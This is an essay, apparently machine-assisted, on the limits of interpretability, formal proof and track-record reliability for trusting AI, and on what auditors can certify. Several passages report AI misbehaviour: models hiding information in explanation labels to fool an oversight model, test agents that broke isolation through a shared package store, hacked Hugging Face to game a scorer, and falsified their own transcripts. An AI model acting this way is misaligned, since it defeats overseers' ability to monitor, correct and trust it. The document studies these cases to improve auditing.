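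A label can predict when a neuron is active without describing what the neuron does. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL by changing the neurons' activity. They found that even the labels with the highest scores had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts in their labels. Better models now write better labels, but a score based only on activity still wouldn't measure whether a neuron has the effect its label implies.

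The model that writes the explanations may also be deceptive. *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín, 2025) showed that language models can hide information in innocent-looking labels. Another model could use this information to predict the network's activity, so the labels scored about as well as honest ones, and a model meant to oversee the process didn't notice. A person who read the labels would have seen good scores but learned something false about the network.

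### Checking a report without trusting its author

Suppose an AI system studies a network and writes a 20-page report, and an auditor reads only the report. I think she can understand the network without having done any of the research, just as students understand photosynthesis from textbooks. If she can predict what will happen when someone switches off a certain part of the network, she has understood that much of it. If all she learns from the report is that the network is safe, she can repeat that conclusion but can't predict anything from it.

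She can check such a report without trusting its author, as long as it makes predictions that someone can test on the network. She should choose which ones to test at random, after the author has finished, and use software that the author did not write or control. If 5% of the predictions were wrong, the probability that 60 random ones would all be right is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

So if all 60 are right, she has good evidence that at least about 95% of the predictions are correct, and she doesn't need to know how the AI system arrived at them.

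This method can't detect what a report leaves out. A report with a thousand true claims about grammar and none about a dangerous behaviour would pass. The auditor could plant a behaviour in a copy of the network and see whether the AI system reports it, but a behaviour that arose in training may be harder to find than a planted one.

### Models that teach their users

An auditor who doesn't understand a written report may want to ask questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should help people understand them through conversation, as a tutor would. The model would track what the user knows and what confuses her, adapt its explanations, and raise points she hadn't thought to ask about. In one hypothetical example, a language model with AlphaZero's knowledge identifies that a chess player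 understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and sets puzzles slightly beyond what the player could solve alone.

The user can test what she has learned on new cases. If a model's output indicates that it rates flowery answers highly, for instance, she should be able to predict how it will rate answers she hasn't asked it about. This test works even if the model's descriptions of itself are unreliable, because she compares her predictions with its actual ratings.

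A model's account of its own behavior may well be unreliable. Kim and colleagues accept that models don't know why they behave as they do, and compare them to native speakers who use grammar correctly but can't explain the rules. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. Its answer to the sum was correct, but it gave the plausible explanation a person would give, that it added the last digits and carried the 1, instead of describing the separate paths the researchers had traced inside it.

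*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the result is hard to reproduce because it depends on the course of the conversation. Two auditors who ask different questions could form different views of the same model. Kim and colleagues suggest ending with a written summary that others can check, but recognise that a conversation may miss important behaviour, especially if the model is deceptive. They think methods that inspect a model's internals may be better when the stakes are high.

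They do suggest combining the two. Researchers would change parts of a model while it explained what was happening, much as surgeons talk to patients during some brain operations. A deceptive model would then have to make its explanation fit what the researchers could measure. This seems worth trying, but researchers can catch a lie this way only if they already know enough about the mechanism to recognise a false account of it.

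### The four-colour theorem

A conversation doesn't prove anything, which raises the question of whether a real proof would be more reliable. Mathematicians have argued since the 1970s about whether they can rely on proofs too long for anyone to read.

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Their proof supposes that some maps need five colours and considers the smallest of these. They showed that it must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and that any map that needs five colours and contains one of these arrangements can be reduced to a smaller map that also needs five. This contradicts the assumption that the first map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours. A computer spent more than 1,000 hours checking the arrangements.

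The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) whether the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was a proof in the traditional sense. He thought a proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could read it from beginning to end and see that the conclusion follows. Nobody had done this for the computer's part. Mathematicians believed the result because they had good reason to think the program and the machine worked, so Tymoczko concluded that the theorem rested partly on an experiment.

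Tymoczko compared the appeal to a computer with an imaginary case in which a community on Mars admires a brilliant mathematician called Simon. Simon publishes ordinary proofs at first, but later starts to leave out long arguments and reports that he has checked them himself. His results are so often right that the others begin to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko did not consider this legitimate mathematics. He thought the appeal to a computer had the same form, and that the important difference was our evidence that computers are reliable.

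Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveyability is a way for people to check a proof, not part of what makes something a proof. This seems right, and it means a better method of checking could replace reading. Reading isn't always reliable. Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and its mistake went unnoticed for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found it.

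In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version of the modern proof of the four colour theorem, including the computer's part, that Coq could verify. Coq is a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from explicit definitions and rules. The part that makes the final decision is small and the same for every theorem, so many people have reason to check it for errors. A mathematician who accepts Gonthier's proof has very strong evidence that the theorem is true. She can understand the overall strategy but may still feel that she doesn't know why four colours are enough.

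### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. It also reports that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the manuscripts came from one AI agent answering a single prompt.

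International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some major claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems, and a solution to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. Mathematicians had not confirmed these claims when the article appeared. An independent group of mathematicians had advised OpenAI on how to publish the results but had not endorsed them.

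OpenAI also released versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a language with a proof checker like Coq's. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, people would have to check the remaining 216 or so. At a month each, which is optimistic for research mathematics, this would take 18 person-years.

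The first corrections came within a day. Techno-Science reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. OpenAI had warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors. The corrections show that the manuscripts needed checking, and the lack of further corrections after one day is little evidence that no errors remain.

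Expert readers can find problems that a proof checker can't detect. In August, OpenAI published a nearly 250-page paper with ten results from an earlier model. Scientific American reports that experts found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't determine whether the theorem is new or important, or give anyone an idea that helps with the next problem. OpenAI plans to fund workshops on understanding the major results, which suggests that publishing a correct proof isn't enough.

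### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker also can't tell whether a statement says what people think it says. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s after more than 350 years of attempts by others, is that for every whole number n above 2, no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy

xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ

Suppose someone writes instead that no x, y and z satisfy the equation for every n above 2 at once. This sounds similar but takes only a few lines to prove. If the equation held for n = 3, squaring both sides would give x⁶ + 2x³y³ + y⁶ = z⁶. If it also held for n = 6, then x⁶ + y⁶ = z⁶. Subtracting gives 2x³y³ = 0, which is impossible for positive numbers. A proof checker would rightly accept this proof, and a careless reader might think it had verified Fermat's Last Theorem.

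Someone therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, but the reader must understand the mathematics. Ideally, the statement also comes from a source other than the system trying to prove it. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's account of the August results, according to which the same model found the arguments and formalised them. This makes an independent reading of the statements more important, though it is not evidence of an error.

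The problem is worse for networks, because the properties people care about are often hard to state. One of the better cases is in *Reluplex* (2017), where Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied small networks for a system that stops drones from colliding with other aircraft. They proved that most of these networks would never advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft was straight ahead and flying towards the drone. To make this precise, they had to specify ranges of speeds and angles, and distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet. The proof covers every possible input within those ranges, which no amount of testing could do. But it doesn't cover an aircraft at 1,400 feet, or one whose distance the sensors have measured wrongly.

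Even this kind of proof may describe a slightly different system from the one people use. Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that some verification programs ignore how computers round numbers, and they found inputs for which the supposedly proven guarantees were false.

Gross and colleagues could prove how accurate their networks were at picking the largest of four numbers because the right answer is never in doubt. Nobody can yet specify which of a language model's possible replies would help someone build a weapon. Until someone can, a proof about the model has to use a substitute, such as a list of forbidden phrases, and the model could do harm without using any of them.

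### Relying on a record of success

Most people who use AI systems have neither a proof nor an explanation. They rely on a system because it has usually been right. Durán and Formanek have tried to say when this is reasonable.

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) starts from Humphreys's observation that scientists can't follow every step of a large simulation. It argues that they can still be justified in believing the results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The paper calls this view computational reliabilism and adapts it from Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. After making a good cup today, a reliable machine is more likely to make another tomorrow than a bad machine that got lucky.

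A run of good results could itself be luck, so Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification tests whether a program solves its equations correctly, and validation tests whether its results match the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Scientists compare models built in different ways. For example, one simulation of a flu epidemic in Italy followed individual people and another followed movements between populations. If both give the same result, it is less likely to come from a peculiarity of either model.
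- **A history of successful and unsuccessful use.**
- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this weak by itself, because an expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic.

They also require reasons to trust these methods, although they admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

Some of this evidence is harder to get for trained networks. A programmer can compare a flu simulation's code with its equations, but nobody wrote down equations for recognising a face. Robustness analysis is also less useful if the models were trained on the same data. If the hospital in Pittsburgh had trained five neural networks on its pneumonia records, all five might have agreed that patients with asthma could go home.

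A good record can still be enough to justify relying on a network. Beisbart gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Comparisons with experimental data show that a high fraction of its predictions are very accurate, so he thinks we are justified in believing its next prediction, or at least in taking it as an excellent approximation. Biologists who doubt a predicted structure can also test it in a laboratory.

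In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the view to machine learning and argues that accuracy alone isn't sufficient. He discusses a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to sort photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals. It was about 95% accurate on more than 1,850 photographs. When Wu and Zhang trained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had found a real pattern in the original data. Durán still considers it unreliable, because it used no scientific concept of criminality and had no connection to what researchers know about the causes of crime. The pattern could have come from how the two groups of photographs were taken. His verdict seems right, but it relies on knowing what a sensible method would look like, and we may not know that for a network that does something new.

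### Rare errors

A reliable algorithm is right most of the time, but it can still make rare, disastrous errors. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses Humphreys's objection that a single error can be serious enough to make us stop calling an algorithm reliable, even if it hardly changes the success rate. For example, a facial recognition system that has been right thousands of times might identify an innocent person as a murderer.

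Durán replies that we should first find out whether the error was random. If it happens again under similar conditions, it is probably systematic. If not, we may have been unlucky, and can go on trusting the algorithm. Few errors by trained networks will count as random, because a network with fixed settings normally gives the same output for the same input. And as a reviewer pointed out to Durán, some processes, such as a rocket launch, can't reasonably be repeated.

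For systematic errors, Durán asks whether the evidence of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. He describes a patient whom the software NarxCare wrongly flagged for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Nobody had checked whether the system could distinguish her medicines from theirs. Asking what went wrong with the evidence helps people learn from a mistake, but in this case they learned which check was missing only after the patient had been flagged.

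The number of tests limits how rare an error they can rule out. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of inputs and passes n random tests without a failure. The largest p that we can't rule out with 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 successful tests, the system could still fail on 0.03% of inputs. If people use it a million times a day, that would be 300 failures a day. To show that failures are rarer than one in a billion, we would need about three billion tests without a failure.

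Critics also doubt that evidence from outside a system can be enough. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, suggests that a device's internal features may be indispensable to its reliability, and identifies opacity about errors as a separate problem. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* objects instead that some uses of machine learning need a moral justification as well as a reliable result, and that this justification has to come from human procedures around the system. For example, someone denied a loan by an algorithm might reasonably want a person to appeal to, even if the algorithm is usually accurate.

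### Inputs unlike those tested

Calculations of reliability from tests all assume that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. Durán gives the example of facial recognition during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people started to wear masks. The software hadn't changed, but its record was based on uncovered faces. He suggests calling an algorithm reliable only under stated conditions, and checking whether those conditions still hold.

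Sometimes nobody notices that the conditions have changed. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996, partly because its engineers had reused software from Ariane 4. The software converted a measurement of horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which can't be larger than 32,767. The measurement never exceeded this limit on Ariane 4, but it did on Ariane 5, which followed a different flight path. The software's excellent record on Ariane 4 was not evidence that it would work on the new rocket.

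A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. In 2015, American regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. They had passed tests for years, but those results showed only how the cars behaved when tested. If a network learned to recognise when it was being tested, its record could be misleading in the same way, even if nobody had intended it.

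An engineer who looked at the rocket's code could have seen that speed mattered. It is much harder to know which changes matter to a trained network. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn et al., 2019) showed that a network which recognised familiar objects in their usual positions misclassified them in 97% of their possible positions. It classified a school bus lying on its side as a snowplough. A person can easily see that this is still a school bus, so someone judging by appearance would have expected the network's good record to apply. To tell whether a new input is similar enough to the old ones, people need some knowledge of what the network responds to, which a record of correct answers doesn't provide.

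## What does each reading imply for an audit?

How much an auditor has to understand depends on the statement she has to sign. Financial auditors don't know how every payment in a large company came about, and their standards allow for this. They can give "reasonable" assurance, meaning they have enough evidence to be confident the accounts are right, or "limited" assurance, meaning roughly that they looked and found nothing wrong. If they can't get enough evidence, they can exclude the part they couldn't check or decline to give an opinion.

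Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors of AI companies state how much assurance they are giving. An auditor who fails to understand a network can therefore still sign a statement, but it will have to cover less.

### A bank with three questions

Suppose that a bank uses a neural network to decide who gets a loan. It also offers its customers an assistant, a language model that answers questions and prepares payments. The assistant has told a customer who was short of money to stop paying her rent. The bank asks an auditor three questions about these systems:

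| Question | Target | Standard | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the lending model use an applicant's postcode? | The effect of one input on decisions | Measure what changing it does | One expert for a week |
| Why did the assistant give the advice about rent? | One answer | Find a change that prevents the answer, and predict which similar conversations will go wrong | A few specialists for some weeks |
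| Would any input make the assistant act against the customer it is helping? | The assistant's behaviour on every possible input | Give an argument that covers all inputs | Unknown |

To answer the postcode question, the auditor can take 10,000 past applications, rerun each with 50 other postcodes, and see whether the decision changes. At 1,000 decisions a second, these 500,000 runs take less than nine minutes. She would spend most of her week checking that the applications are typical and that the model she tested is the one the bank uses.

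If changing only the postcode changes even one decision, the model uses the postcode, but if no decision changes, the model might still use it for applications unlike the ones the auditor tested. The model could also use other inputs that reveal the postcode. For example, if the form records the distance to the nearest branch, and almost everyone 14 kilometres away lives in the same district, the model can treat that district differently without being given a postcode. The auditor can look for this by training a separate program to guess the postcode from the other inputs, and then changing the inputs that reveal it.

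The auditor doesn't need to know how the network combines its inputs to certify that changing only the postcode altered the decision on, say, 212 of the 10,000 applications. She shouldn't certify that the model treats all districts fairly, because her test didn't cover that.

For the question about rent, she can first rerun the conversation. Suppose the assistant gives the bad advice in 31 of 100 reruns, but in only 2 of 100 after she removes an old leaflet about debt that the assistant had looked up. That would be strong evidence that the leaflet contributed. Explaining why the model misread the leaflet is harder. At the speed and success rate of Anthropic's researchers in March 2025, tracing the ten tokens where the advice goes wrong would take about 30 hours and give her a satisfying account of two or three of them.

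If nobody can explain the misreading, the auditor can report what happened in the reruns and say that the mechanism is unknown. The bank would know how to prevent this answer, but not which other documents might lead to a similar one.

The question about every possible input is very different. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. One example is enough to show that the assistant can act against a customer, and anyone might understand it at once. Showing that it never will requires an argument that covers all the prompts, and nobody has produced one for a large language model. The auditor can sign a statement that searchers found no such input, and specify how many people searched, for how long and with what access. NASA's engineers made a similar statement about Toyota's throttle software, and added that they had not proved it safe.

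The auditor can often say something more useful about the software around the model. Suppose a short, ordinary program sends a payment only after the customer has typed in the amount and the recipient. If the assistant has no other way to reach the payment system, she can check this program and certify that the assistant can't send money by itself, whatever anyone types. The assistant could still persuade a customer to make a bad payment.

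### More staff, smaller claims or other evidence

If only the one-expert reading is true, the bank can solve the problem by assigning more people. Suppose the lending model has 30 inputs and any two of them together might reveal an applicant's district. Checking all 435 pairs at an hour each would take one expert almost 11 weeks, but a team of 11 could finish in a week. If the bank gave the job to one analyst for a week and then reported that its model was too complex to check, it would have shown only that it assigned too few people.

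If the team reading is true, hiring won't help within the time available, so the bank has to reduce what the auditors need to understand. It can narrow the claim, for instance to conversations in English about existing accounts, or use a simpler model. Rudin's three-rule model predicted rearrest as well as a commercial tool, and if a similar table of points predicted the bank's losses well enough, anyone could read it to check whether it used postcodes. The bank can also limit what the system does. If the assistant can move at most £200 per customer per day, a failure that affects 50 customers costs at most £10,000 a day, whether or not anyone understands it.

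If the in-principle reading is true, no budget would be enough for that target and standard. The bank would then have to rely on evidence such as computer-checked proofs, testable predictions, and the system's track record.

An auditor who has to sign by March usually can't tell whether a target is beyond all humans or only beyond her team, but this makes little difference to her decision because she has the same options either way. The distinction matters more when the bank plans next year's work. If the target is only beyond this year's team, the bank has a reason to pay for better tools and try again. If the bank accepts without good evidence that no human could ever understand the target, it may stop funding work that would have succeeded.

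### When the model changes before the study ends

A team that studies a model for a year may finish after the company has replaced it. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led an index by the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many tests of how capable models are, for about a year. Since February 2024, the leader has changed 17 times, and the median model has stayed at the top for about seven weeks. These figures may change slightly, because Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new method for calculating the index, published on 4 November 2026.

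A bank may keep using an assistant long after a competitor has released a better one, so seven weeks is too short an estimate of how long an audit stays relevant. But a model can change while keeping its name. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model and the software around it and people start using it differently.

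The bank would need about 74 people to finish in seven weeks what ten people could do in a year. If everyone had to coordinate with everyone else, the number of pairs who had to coordinate would rise from 45 to 2,701.

How much of the work carries over depends on how the developer made the new model. If the developer trained the old model a little further, many of its neurons may still do what they did before, and the team can check its labels against the new version. If the developer started again from random weights, neuron 5,000 in the new model has no particular connection to neuron 5,000 in the old one, so the labels are useless. Knowledge of a mechanism may survive even then. Gao and colleagues predicted from a sparse model that long lists would cause a certain mistake, and ordinary models of similar ability made it too.

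The auditor can check with little work how much of the old model's report still applies to the new model. She could test 60 of the report's predictions, chosen at random, on the new one. If 57 are right, most of the report probably still holds, although the three failures might be the ones that matter. If only 30 are right, the team has to start again.

Tests and tools usually carry over better than findings. The auditor could rerun the postcode test on a new lending model in nine minutes. Her statement about the payment program would remain true for any assistant, as long as nobody changed the program or gave the assistant another way to send money.

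Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the conditions its conclusion depends on, such as the model's version and safety settings. The conclusion would lapse when these change materially. They would examine a company's management once or twice a year, review new models when they appear, and monitor fast-changing behaviour automatically. They acknowledge there is no consensus yet on how large a change should require a new audit.

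### Six days of investigation at OpenAI

A 2026 investigation shows what a small team can do with very little time and a lot of AI assistance. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. OpenAI later asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behavior.

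METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents that had them began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but the agents found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 joined the attack.

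Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and they talked with nine OpenAI researchers. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take one person more than 30 working years. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI, and checked what they could by hand.

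The investigators also found a good way to test whether they had enough data. During their second visit, they chose 100 messages at random and tried to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, but the investigators could trace only three of these to the roughly 285 transcripts they had then. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and supplied many more. The final set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Without this check, the investigators might not have known that they were missing most of the evidence.

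The investigation changed the explanation for the attack. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had followed OpenAI's first account and described the attack as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the summary by Redwood's investigator, lists finding solutions among the other reasons that agents gave.

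This explains the agents' reasons only in terms of what they wrote while working. It doesn't explain what happened inside the networks, or why training had produced models that would do this. The seven questions OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on didn't include the origin of the behaviour in training or the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators also couldn't rerun the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. An auditor in that position can't do what the bank's auditor did with the leaflet.

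METR describes several weaknesses in the AI analysts. One overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description, the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

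Some of the records were also false, because the agents had found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. At least 96 transcripts contained such substitutions. All the substitutions the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and more skilful ones would have been harder to find.

METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging future investigations. It stands by its conclusions, which it calls preliminary. The team learned a great deal for three people with six days, and they were careful to state what they had not established.

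### What lenders have to explain

METR and Redwood could investigate because OpenAI invited them. A bank that rejects an applicant has a legal duty to explain the decision, even if its model is hard to understand.

In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders in the United States, stated that lenders must give rejected applicants specific and accurate reasons even if they use complex algorithms. The bureau was reminding them of an existing law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (CFPB, 2022). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* explains that the requirement covered models so opaque that the lender itself can't accurately identify the reasons. Under that interpretation, a lender with such a model must find a way to explain it or stop using it for these decisions.

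The CFPB withdrew its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) on 12 May 2025. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker* lists it among nearly 70 guidance documents that the Bureau revoked that month under new leadership. The withdrawal did not repeal the Act, which still entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons and has no exception for complex models. A court could well reach the same conclusion without the circular, but lenders no longer have the Bureau's explicit statement. The Act also generally gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision, so a year-long study would come too late for an individual case. The applicant's right to reasons does not entitle an outside auditor to time with the model.

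European law gives the applicant somewhat more. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated the customer's credit as too poor. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that the customer is entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

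The Court didn't require the company to hand over its algorithm, and held that an algorithm alone would not be a good enough explanation. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company has to explain the procedure and principles it applied. If this would reveal trade secrets, a court can examine them in closed session. The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell customers how different personal data would have changed the result.

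This is an intervention test, and a lender can pass it without understanding its whole network. It could tell an applicant, for example, that it would have approved the loan if her income had been £3,000 higher. That answer could be true and still mislead her if other changes would also have been enough, such as £2,000 less debt or a different postcode. A lender that mentioned only her income would then be hiding what she most needed to know to challenge the decision.

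The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that make or use high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess people's credit. Under Article 13, the maker must design the system so that a bank can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions covering its accuracy and known risks. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice when something is wrong, and override or stop it. An employee can meet this standard without being able to explain what individual neurons do. The EU has postponed these duties for credit systems until 2 December 2027.

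The two articles don't give independent auditors a right to examine the model. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that systems used in lending must pass an external assessment before they go on the market, but this appears to be a mistake, because under Article 43 the maker of a credit-scoring system carries out the assessment itself. For the largest general-purpose models, the Fortune piece mentions a separate provision in the EU's code of practice that developers should give external evaluators free access for testing.

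### Auditing the companies that make the models

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of the companies that develop the most capable models. The law (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement begins a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so no company has had to undergo one yet.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that each large developer will have to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier AI models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI* says that the developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents it has published in redacted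 form. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

This access could be extensive, but the auditor's required conclusion is fairly modest. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, says that the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". Developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and an auditor doesn't need to know how a company's models work to check whether it followed its plan. A company could pass while admitting that nobody can rule out harmful behaviour on some unusual input. The audit could still reveal that a company had skipped tests it promised to run, which research on neurons would not show.

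Brundage and colleagues propose more demanding audits. Their paper appeared in January 2026 with the launch of an institute that Brundage, formerly a head of policy research at OpenAI, founded to promote such audits. It has no legal force. They describe four levels of assurance and give rough estimates of the cost, which they call very uncertain:

| Level | Time | Main access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
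| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Some access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, internal safety documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | The internals of all models, the training data and relevant internal messages | Several million dollars a year |
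| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware and short-notice visits | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level for all developers of leading models and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At the first level, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Including the length of the testing lets readers judge how much to rely on this conclusion. It could be wrong if the model has abilities that only more sophisticated testing would reveal, or if the company has concealed something.

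Research on how the models work internally becomes a major part of the audit only at the third level, which Brundage and colleagues consider at least very difficult at present. They think the fourth is not yet feasible. Much of the extra work at these levels goes into making sure the company is telling the truth, for instance by accounting for all its computing power so that it can't train a model in secret. This is valuable, but an honest company may not know whether some input would make its model act against its users, so an auditor can't find out just by verifying what the company believes. Brundage and colleagues accept that even after a third-level audit, the methods companies use to make models behave as intended might have unknown weaknesses.

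Outsiders may also see only part of what an auditor finds. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the Illinois law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted audit reports. But developers must keep them while they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards.
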